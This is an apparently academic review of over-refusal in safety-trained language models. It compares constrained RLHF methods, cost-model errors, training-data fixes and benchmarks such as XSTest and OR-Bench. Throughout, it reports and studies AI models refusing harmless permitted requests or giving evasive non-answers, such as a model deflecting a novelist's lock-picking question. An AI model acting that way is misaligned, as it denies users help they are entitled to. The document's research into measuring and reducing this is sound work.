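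Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, using three random seeds for each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. They judged safety with the cost model and helpfulness by how often a reply received a higher reward than its Safe RLHF counterpart.

| Method and weighting | Safe replies | Reward compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
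| RAD, equal weights | 92% | About equal |
| RAD, three curves rising towards the worst replies | 96% | About equal |
| RAD, weight rising in a straight line | 94% | Lower |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | Lower |
| RAD, costs around the 90th percentile | 88% | Lower |

The worst-tenth version produced more safe replies than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost. This directly supports the claim that average cost is a poor target, although the version's lower reward suggests a tradeoff between safety and reward. The three rising curves showed no visible loss of reward. The methods used different learning algorithms, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

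On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the worst-tenth version less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9%. That gap is small compared with the variation between seeds. The exponential weighting, one of the rising curves, did better: it was rated less harmful 28.0% of the time and more harmful 19.9%. A model that refused every request would also do well on HarmBench, and Chittepu and colleagues did not run a matching test on harmless requests.

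## The case for changing the cost signal and the training prompts

Adaptive multipliers, fixed weights and stricter limits all depend on the cost model's scores. Some researchers think over-refusal comes from those scores and the training prompts. If a cost model scores harmless answers as harmful, or if a model learns to refuse any request that resembles a harmful one, changing the limit may only replace needless refusals with harmful answers.

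### Which scoring errors a limit can fix

In the worked example with β = 1, a weight of 0.8 gives an average cost of −3.66. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses if the cost model makes an error of 3 points and the developer keeps the same weight or the same limit.

| Error in the cost model | Weight fixed at 0.8 | Limit fixed at −3.66 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
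| Every reply scores 3 points too high | 10% | 72% |
| Only answers to harmless prompts score 3 points too high | 56% | 41% |

If every cost score is 3 points too high, a refusal still lowers the score by as much as before, so the fixed-weight model doesn't change. The limit becomes 3 points stricter than the developer intended, but loosening it to −0.66 corrects this.

An error that affects only harmless answers has no such fix. With this error, a refusal seems to save 9 points on a harmless prompt instead of 6. To get needless refusals back to 10%, the developer would have to lower the weight to 0.53, and the model would then refuse 63% of harmful prompts instead of 99%.

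### How rankings can mislead a cost model

Pandit and colleagues blame such errors on the rankings that Safe RLHF uses to train its cost model. Suppose annotators label replies A and B safe but rank B as more harmful. The ranking pushes B's cost up, while the safety label pushes it down. With A's cost held at −0.9, N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on B's cost c is

$$-N\log\sigma(c+0.9)-K\log\sigma(-c)$$

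This is lowest where σ(c)(1 + e^(c+0.9)) = N/K. B's cost rises above zero, into the unsafe range, once there are more than about 1.73 comparisons per label. K replies form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five replies give two comparisons per label, and B's cost settles at about 0.12.

However, the example gives rankings more influence than they have in the published Safe RLHF loss. That loss counts a reply's label each time the reply appears in a pair, so N/K is 1 however many replies there are. B's cost then settles at −0.45, which is safe. The example also depends on holding A's cost fixed. If training could lower A's cost too, it could satisfy the ranking while keeping both costs below zero. Rankings can therefore override safety labels in some conditions, but the example doesn't show that they must, or that the problem grows with the dataset.

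Pandit and colleagues' method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), trains the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, plus a new classification layer, on 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the reply is more likely to be unsafe. The training data included harmless replies with alarming words, such as lessons on ethical hacking, to teach the classifier to judge replies by their meaning.

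### Testing the old and new cost models

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues generated replies to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF model and a CS-RLHF model. Each method's cost model scored all the replies, and human experts checked those it classified as safe.

| Replies from | Scored by | Called safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF model | Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF model | CS-RLHF cost model | 786 | 714 |
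| CS-RLHF model | Safe RLHF cost model | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF model | CS-RLHF cost model | 898 | 842 |

With either cost model, more than 90% of the replies classified as safe were safe, but the old model classified most safe replies as unsafe.

The team also retrained the new classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and tested both cost models on 1,000 examples from the matching test set. The old cost model flagged 422 of the 466 safe replies as unsafe and missed none of the 534 unsafe ones. The new one flagged 22 safe replies and missed 8 unsafe ones. Using the same training data makes the comparison fairer, although the new classifier also started from a model with prior safety training.

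The old cost model's results are hard to reconcile with other measurements. It classified 57.8% of the test examples correctly, while Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their three cost models. Peng and colleagues found that a cost model rated 90.58% of a Safe RLHF model's replies safe, compared with 9.4% here.

Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but the scale of the cost scores could also contribute. Safe replies should score below zero, yet the old model's scores in the published XSTest examples all lie between 0.586 and 0.985. The paper doesn't explain how the team converted them. A misplaced dividing line between safe and unsafe would make nearly every reply look unsafe. If that is what happened, a looser limit could correct the error without a new cost model.

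### What the XSTest counts measure

The XSTest benchmark contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Here are the numbers of replies that each judge counted as correct:

| Judge | Safe RLHF model, harmless prompts | Safe RLHF model, harmful prompts | CS-RLHF model, harmless prompts | CS-RLHF model, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 | 86 | 51 |
| CS-RLHF cost model | 225 | 187 | 241 | 193 |
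| Human judges | 221 | 179 | 225 | 191 |

Pandit and colleagues call the counts for harmless prompts "correct non-refusals", but a cost model rates only whether a reply is safe. The counts for harmful prompts are consistent with this. The old cost model was so strict that it would have scored close to 200, not 14, if it had earned a point for each harmful prompt it flagged. It evidently lost points by labeling refusals unsafe.

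The Safe RLHF model may therefore have answered more harmless prompts than the figure of 18 suggests. Human judges counted 221 of its replies, or 88%, as correct. If they counted only real answers as correct, the model answered most harmless prompts despite the harsh scorer. But if they judged only safety, some of the 221 may be needless refusals.

A harsh cost model can cause over-refusal only if it scores refusals lower than answers to the same prompts. In the published examples, the old cost model scored refusals of four harmful requests between 0.794 and 0.985. It scored helpful answers about killing time at an airport (0.586) and beating the competition at a bake sale (0.724) lower. The comparison is indirect because the prompts differ, but it gives no sign that the model favoured refusals.

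It is also doubtful that the Safe RLHF model was trained against scores this harsh. If nine in ten replies had stayed above zero, a limit of 0 would probably have made the multiplier grow out of control, but Dai and colleagues reported no such growth.

The comparison between the two language models is more relevant to over-refusal. Human judges counted 225 correct replies to harmless prompts from the CS-RLHF model and 221 from the Safe RLHF model, a gap of less than two percentage points. CS-RLHF improved replies to harmful prompts more, but on this test it hardly changed replies to harmless ones.

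The labelling rule may be one reason, because annotators marked any reply with information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. The paper treats the novelist's lock-picking question as a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into giving unsafe output. The CS-RLHF model replied that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Its cost model gave this evasive answer a score close to zero. A cost model that no longer penalises alarming words can therefore still steer the language model away from a useful answer.

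### A penalty that switches off at the limit

With its fixed penalty on excess cost, CS-RLHF has this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-\tau,\,0\big)$$

Training also includes the usual KL penalty. In theory, a large λ needn't increase over-refusal here. In the worked example, with a weight of 2 and a limit of −5, the best model refuses 37.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 99% under an ordinary penalty. Any weight above 1.07 gives the same result, because exceeding the limit by one point gains at most 1.07 points of net reward.

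Developers don't know that threshold in advance, so Pandit and colleagues give a weight meant to be large enough in every case. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, and the developer will accept an average cost up to ε above the limit, they require λ ≥ R_max/ε. But the proof assumes that a model within the limit scores at least zero, which holds if rewards are never negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the required weight is 2R_max/ε.

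Suppose a safe reply has a reward of −2 and a cost of 0, while an unsafe reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.6. With a limit of 0 and a tolerance of 0.5, the published formula gives a weight of 4. The unsafe reply then scores 2 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4, which is higher than the safe reply's −2, so the best model breaks the limit by more than the tolerance. With a weight of 8, the unsafe reply scores −2.8, which is lower than the safe reply's score.

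The team chose a weight of 20 after trying others. With weights between 3 and 10 that changed during training, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all replies were safe, but many had low rewards. The comparison varied both the size of the weight and whether it stayed fixed. The loss of helpfulness at 30 is unexpected, because in theory any weight above the threshold gives the same model.

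The published settings for CS-RLHF list cost limits of −0.4 and −0.5, but the cost can't fall below 0. If training used these values as written, every model was over the limit and the penalty always applied. CS-RLHF would then have been ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight of 20.

Small batches could also make the model too cautious. The method applies the limit to each batch, and the listed settings use four prompts per device. In the worked example, a model that refuses only harmful prompts exactly meets a limit of −3.2. But 41% of random batches of four contain only harmless prompts, and their average cost is −2, which is above the limit. If each device checked its own batch, these batches would trigger the penalty, and the model could lower their cost only by refusing harmless prompts.

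The team tested the cost model and the penalty separately on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to obtain harmful content:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe replies | Safe and helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
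| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Changing the cost model alone raised the share of safe replies by 14 points, and changing the objective alone raised it by 10.5. Changing both raised it by 34.5 points. This is good evidence that both the cost signal and the way training uses it matter. These figures don't measure whether the model refused fewer harmless requests.

### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

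Even with perfect scores, a model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied this with a formula for how training on prompt x with reply y changes the model's output for another prompt x′:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\,|x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

η is the learning rate, G is the error on x that training corrects, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. The team applied the formula to the first word of a reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

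Researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The two larger models gave safe responses to over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. K between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout training. During the early and middle stages of training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

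Refusals are also repetitive, which strengthens the effect. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* found that harmful prompts produce similar parameter updates, which add up along a few directions. Those updates align more closely with learning to refuse harmless lookalikes than with learning to answer them. This can happen even when every training label is correct.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the wording that models learn to associate with refusals. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

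An uncensored 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71% when ordinary examples made up 80% of the training weight. The model refused less often when the requests were reworded further, rejecting 45% of the versions least like the originals.

### Choosing better harmless prompts

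Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers, as training data. They compared training on 248 of these examples with training on about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Both sets also included refusals of harmful requests. The first four rows below give refusal rates on harmless prompts, and the last gives the share of harmful requests that the Llama 3 model didn't refuse.

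| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples reduced needless refusals far more than the much larger general dataset did. But they also increased the share of harmful requests the model complied with, so part of the improvement came from making the model less cautious overall. The test detected refusals by matching phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss many evasive answers.

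Reinforcement learning caused over-refusal on a narrower range of requests. With Alpaca examples, the same model refused no school maths problems and 7% of everyday requests, but 98% of the OR-Bench lookalikes. The matched examples reduced refusals of the lookalikes to 57%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that got through rose from 8% to 25%. A model trained this way can seem normal in everyday use and still refuse most harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

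Lu and colleagues instead added a training stage before refusal training. It adjusts the model's internal representations to separate harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes, which should reduce K. On OR-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34% of harmless lookalikes after ordinary safety training and 71% with the extra stage, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same lookalike prompts directly to the fine-tuning data raised compliance to only 53%, so how training used the prompts also mattered. The new method had a small drawback, as an automated judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in 45.8% of direct comparisons.

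*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* combines a similar separation step with a change to the updates themselves. When the model learns to answer a harmless lookalike, the method removes the part of the update that lies along the main refusal directions. It leaves updates from harmful prompts unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse those. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results on a harder set of OR-Bench prompts were:

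| Training | Compliance with harmless lookalikes | Safety on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 mixed examples | 66% | 96% |
| Same data, separation step only | 69% | 96% |
| Same data, modified updates only | 72% | 95% |
| Same data, both changes | 77% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the 500 examples, which included 100 harmless lookalikes, and the special methods added 11 points. A developer with an over-cautious model might therefore add suitable harmless prompts before trying a more complicated method. That won't always be enough. For Google's Gemma-7B, the same ordinary fine-tuning lowered compliance on this test from 62% to 58%, while the full method raised it to 70%.

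### Limiting refusals directly

A cost limit restricts harmful replies but sets no limit on needless refusals. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, add one. Their training keeps the model close to a helpful reference model while requiring

$$\pi(y_r\,|\,x)\ge\varepsilon_U\ \text{for unsafe prompts},\qquad \pi(y_r\,|\,x)\le\varepsilon_H\ \text{for safe prompts}$$

where y_r is a refusal. The model must refuse every unsafe prompt with at least probability ε_U and every safe prompt with at most probability ε_H. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, so low refusal rates on easy questions can't make up for a high rate on a sensitive one.

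A simpler version in the worked example shows why this could help. With only a cost limit, a model that refused 5% of harmless prompts also refused about 91% of harmful ones. If the developer raises the cost weight to 2 but also deducts 8 points of reward for each refusal of a harmless prompt, the model still refuses 5% of harmless prompts but now refuses almost all harmful ones. It improves because training now uses information about which prompts are harmless.

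The cap can also conflict with a strict cost limit. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and 5% of harmless ones, its average cost is −3.44, so no model in the example can satisfy both the cap and a limit of −5. The developer has to relax one.

Hounie and colleagues' method lets training relax the requirement for individual prompts, with a penalty that the developer sets. In tests on small language models, it reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. However, a cap on refusals doesn't stop a model from giving evasive answers, so developers still have to check whether its replies are useful.

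### Scoring the right response to each request

Another remedy is to make the score depend on whether the model should answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed a system of this type at OpenAI. Written policies sort requests into those that the model should refuse briefly, decline with more care, or answer. A grading model then checks simple statements about the reply, such as whether it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A weighted sum of the results is added to the ordinary helpfulness reward:

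$$R_{\mathrm{total}}=R_{\mathrm{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each φ is a feature based on the grader's judgements, usually the probability that a statement is true, and w is its weight. A refusal can therefore score well on a harmful request and badly on a harmless one. This removes the incentive to over-refuse in the worked example, where a refusal has the same low cost on any prompt.

The 6,700 safety-related training conversations supported this aim by including borderline requests that the model should answer, such as classifying harmful text without creating more. The final model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human safety feedback had lowered the score on this measure.

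The rules work only if the grader can apply them. The smallest of four grading models judged 44% of the statements correctly, while the largest judged 94%. A weak grader could reward a refusal where the policy calls for an answer. The team also had to write detailed policies and tune the grader's instructions on 518 replies they labelled by hand.

OpenAI's later safe-completion training, which taught GPT-5 to give partial answers, is based instead on whether the reply is safe. The model therefore doesn't have to guess the user's intent when a request has both harmless and harmful uses. CS-RLHF's cost model also scores the reply, but its strict labels can discourage useful information. Scoring replies reduces over-refusal only if the scores also reward the safe help that is still possible.

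### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them tell a harmless request from a harmful one. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that current open models often use this reasoning to justify a decision they would have made anyway. In tests on 1,000 harmful prompts, four models rarely considered a harmful interpretation in their reasoning. When they did, their final answers tended to become less safe.

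The SEAR method gives the reasoning and the answer separate rewards. On harmful prompts, it rewards the model for exploring unsafe possibilities in its reasoning but requires a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. The model is meant to refuse after examining what the request could mean, instead of reacting to its wording.

Applying a combined reward to the whole response made the reasoning more harmful than necessary, even on ordinary tasks, and made answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately made training more stable. Kim and Kumar report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its type and size. But the method deliberately produces unsafe reasoning, so a developer who shows that reasoning to users could expose material kept out of the final answer.

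### A better signal still leaves a choice

Defenders of constrained training can accept this evidence and still argue that developers need a limit or a weight on cost. The equivalence argument holds for any reward and cost scores. A better cost model or better training data may move the frontier outward, but the developer still has to decide how many needless refusals it will accept to prevent one harmful answer.

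Xue and colleagues found such a trade-off when they changed how closely the harmless training examples matched the harmful ones. With close matches, the Llama 3 model refused 21% of everyday requests and failed to refuse 8% of harmful ones. With looser matches, needless refusals rose to 55%, while failures on harmful requests fell to 3.5%. Even looser matches gave 60% and 4.2%, worse than the second result on both measures. Better data can rule out poor options like the third, but it can't show which of the first two is preferable.

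## How the frontier is measured across cost limits

To compare remedies for over-refusal, a developer needs a curve for each method that shows how helpful its models are at each level of harm. Comparing one model from each method isn't enough, because one may simply be stricter than the other. The curve usually comes from a sweep, a series of training runs that differ only in the cost limit or the weight on cost.

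### Running a sweep

The developer first fixes everything except the limit: the starting model, the training prompts, the reward and cost models, the KL penalty and the number of steps. The starting model strongly affects over-refusal. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave different models increasing amounts of safety training. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench test and 70% of those in its hardest subset, while Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable. Fixing the KL coefficient β isn't enough if the method strengthens the penalty as λ grows, as Safe RLHF does, so the developer also records how far each trained model has moved from the reference model.

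The developer next chooses which cost limits to test. The useful range runs from the average cost of a model trained for reward alone down to that of a model that refuses everything. In the worked example with β = 1, that range is −0.41 to −8, but refusals of harmless prompts rise from 5% to 37.5% between −3.2 and −5. Evenly spaced limits would put few runs in that stretch. The developer can use a few pilot runs to find where refusals climb, and then test more limits there.

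Each limit needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. The fixed-weight baseline needs as many settings and seeds as the constrained method. Testing six limits and six weights with three seeds each takes 36 runs. If each run takes 10 to 20 hours, as one round of Safe RLHF did, the sweep would occupy an eight-GPU server for 15 to 30 days. The developer should also decide in advance which saved version of each model to test, so that neither method looks better by luck because more of its versions were tried.

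Every model then answers three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "How do I get a red wine stain out of cotton?" | Quality of the answer |
| Harmless but alarming | "How do I kill a Python process?" | Refusals and evasive answers |
| Harmful | "How do I kill a person?" | Harmful content |

Leaving out the middle set can hide over-refusal entirely. One Llama 3 model described earlier refused no school maths problems but refused 98% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

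The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message, must also stay the same. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) added a system prompt that told models to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by roughly 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones, with no change to the model itself.

Finally, the developer plots harm on one axis and helpfulness or over-refusal on the other, with error bars. Chance enters in two ways: another seed would produce a slightly different model, and another set of prompts would produce a different score. If S seeds have an average refusal rate p and a standard deviation s on the same n prompts, a rough standard error is

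$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose three seeds refuse 6%, 10% and 14% of 250 harmless prompts. The standard error of the mean refusal rate is about 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 16%. The interval should be wider still, because three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well. Using four times as many prompts would reduce the standard error only to 2.5 points.

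Published error bars often leave out some sources of uncertainty. Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same responses three times. Safe RLHF's model beat the starting model on helpfulness 59.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That standard deviation reflects only GPT-4's inconsistency. With 129 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 4 points.

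After plotting both curves, the developer compares the two methods' helpfulness at the same measured harm and, ideally, the same KL divergence. Testing every model on the same prompts makes this comparison more precise, because an unusually hard prompt affects both methods.

### Limits from different cost models

Each cost model has its own scale, so limits aren't directly comparable between papers that use different cost models. Suppose a second cost model in the worked example scores every reply 2 points lower than the first. At a limit of −5, training against the first cost model makes the language model refuse 37.5% of harmless prompts. Training against the second makes it refuse about 4%, because −5 on the second scale corresponds to −3 on the first.

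A chart with the cost limit on the horizontal axis would make these two runs look very different, even though both are on the same frontier. It is better to put measured harm on that axis and label each point with its cost limit.

If a paper does need to compare limits, it can state how far each one lies between two reference points:

$$\text{position}=\frac{C_{\text{free}}-\tau}{C_{\text{free}}-C_{\text{refuse}}}$$

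C_free is the average cost of the model trained for reward alone, C_refuse is the average cost of refusing everything, and τ is the limit. In the example, a limit of −5 is 60% of the way to total refusal with the first cost model and 34% with the second. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change this position. Neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, as long as all the averages use the same prompts. But the formula can't correct a cost model that scores harmless answers too harshly compared with refusals.

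### Evaluations that flatter the trained model

Reusing the reward and cost models from training is the easiest way to score a sweep, but these models tend to overrate the result because reinforcement learning also favours replies that they score well by mistake.

In Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B, for example, the cost model's estimate of the share of safe replies was 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's before training and 39 points higher after Safe RLHF. GPT-4o may apply a stricter standard, which could account for some of the increase in the gap. A developer can reduce the problem by training separate scorers on preference data not used in the main training, and by having people rate a sample of replies.

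Judging helpfulness on harmful prompts creates a different bias. Safe RLHF's evaluation used the same prompts to measure helpfulness and safety. When someone asks for help with a crime, the best reply may be a polite refusal with some sensible advice, so a cautious model can earn a high helpfulness score. In early experiments, Wachi and colleagues thought that Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety received higher helpfulness ratings than their replies deserved.

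They therefore switched to separate sets, measuring helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and safety on 83 prompts from the Safe RLHF study that were likely to provoke unsafe replies. This removed the unearned credit for refusing harmful requests. But they had chosen the 129 prompts for being unlikely to lead to harmful content, so a model that refused only alarming-looking questions could still do well on both sets.

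The win rate also depends on the opponent. Wachi and colleagues' safety-only model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness 60.5% of the time on the harmless prompts. Alpaca-7B is a weak opponent, and better answers to some questions can make up for refusals of others. For example, if one model answers every harmless question and beats the starting model 70% of the time, its win rate is 70%. If another refuses 15% of the questions but wins 85% of the time when it answers, its win rate is 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%, counting refusals as losses. The second model looks slightly better despite its refusals. Counting refusals separately would show the difference, as would having judges compare the two trained models directly.

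### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions by hand for XSTest, 25 of each of ten types. Some use figures of speech, such as "killing time", or words with two meanings. Others ask about violence in video games, historical events, definitions of sensitive terms or the private details of fictional characters. The team then edited the questions slightly to make 200 harmful counterparts, which help identify models that answer everything.

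Three of the XSTest researchers labelled the original models' replies as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counted as full compliance, even if it was wrong or irrelevant, so a low refusal rate on XSTest doesn't mean the answers were useful. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%.

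One question changes the overall XSTest score by 0.4 percentage points and the score for its question type by 4, so small differences between types mean little. Röttger and colleagues also warn that XSTest can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model is well calibrated. Cui and colleagues report that by 2024 Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the harmless questions properly. XSTest can still distinguish between the small models used in most cost-limit experiments, but stronger models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them well.

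OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests per category. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each request as five that only looked harmful. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt could still be included if the answer was safe.

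In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. Cui and colleagues say the share before the vote was below 10%, so 1.8% is a pessimistic estimate.

Even a small rate of labelling errors could matter for OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so this selection rule would favour any mislabelled as safe. At an error rate of 1.8%, the full benchmark would contain about 1,450 harmful prompts, more than the whole hard subset. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports many unsafe prompts labelled as safe in OR-Bench. A developer who relies on the hard subset should have people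 check a sample, because correctly refusing a mislabelled prompt counts as over-refusal.

The selection rule also means that a score on the hard subset doesn't estimate how often users meet needless refusals. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of the hard subset. The full-set figure doesn't reflect everyday use either, because every prompt in OR-Bench was chosen because it looks harmful.

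Fixed tests also miss weaknesses specific to one model. Zhou and colleagues' method deletes parts of a refused prompt until it finds the smallest phrase that still triggers a refusal, then builds new harmless prompts around that phrase. On six models, these prompts raised the average refusal rate by 19.3% compared with existing tests. Using a separate test for each model in a sweep would make the points incomparable, so the developer could pool prompts generated from several of the trained models and test every model on the same set.

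Model rankings can also depend on the test. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B on different safety datasets with identical settings. The table gives refusal rates on harmless prompts after training on WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples, or on LIS, their own set of 2,400.

| Over-refusal test | Trained on WildJailbreak | Trained on LIS |
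|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.4% | 34.8% |
| OKTest | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| PHTest | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| EvoRefuse | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| FalseReject | 48.7% | 10.5% |

LIS did far better on FalseReject, whose construction method had inspired part of the LIS data. Li and colleagues combined these tests with several safety tests into a single score, which was 82.3 for LIS and 79.4 for WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, WildJailbreak would have scored higher, by 82.4 to 79.5. Which dataset scores higher therefore depends on the choice of tests, and the same could be true of comparisons between training methods.

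### Detecting refusals and evasive answers

The easiest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared both this method and GPT-4's judgments with their own labels. The percentages below combine full and partial refusals.

| Model and prompts | Human labels | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt, harmless | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
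| Llama 2 without system prompt, harmless | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4, harmless | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B without safety prompt, harmful | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

All three methods ranked the five tested set-ups in the same order on harmless prompts, but their refusal rates differed widely. Phrase matching counted a sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". GPT-4 missed most partial refusals and refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful replies.

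A phrase search also counts an evasive answer as a success because the answer contains no refusal phrase. This can distort a comparison across cost limits. If a tighter limit pushed a model from open refusals to vague answers, measured over-refusal would fall even though users were getting no more help.

A judge model can be used to check whether replies lack substance. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each reply was safe and, if so, how informative it was on a scale of 1 to 10. They also built a control model that refused almost everything, and it scored about 5. Without that control, a reader might assume that a 5 meant a moderately informative answer. Only safe replies received a score, so the averages for two models can cover different prompts. In a sweep of cost limits, the developer could score every reply to the harmless prompts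 and include a model that always refuses as a reference.

Judges make mistakes about harm as well. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, with five human raters on 1,000 requests. When cases that people marked uncertain are left out, the model agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 75.48% of the time, so a large part of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about what counts as harmful.

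### The 2026 audit of refusal and compliance

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with publicly available weights on OR-Bench, XSTest and two tests about demographic groups. The audit covered more than 7.1 million replies. Two judge models, from the Llama and Qwen families, labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench with the Llama judge:

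| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones are independent failures. But Cui and colleagues had found that, among 32 earlier models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

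Part of the contrast comes from one model, Airavata-7B, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the audit's full OR-Bench results becomes about −0.38. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.3 with every model included. The results table has 22 rows, although the paper counts 21 models. The audit's results therefore fit a weak trade-off across models better than complete independence. The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues used the hard subset for harmless prompts and counted refusals of harmful ones, although a model can answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing it.

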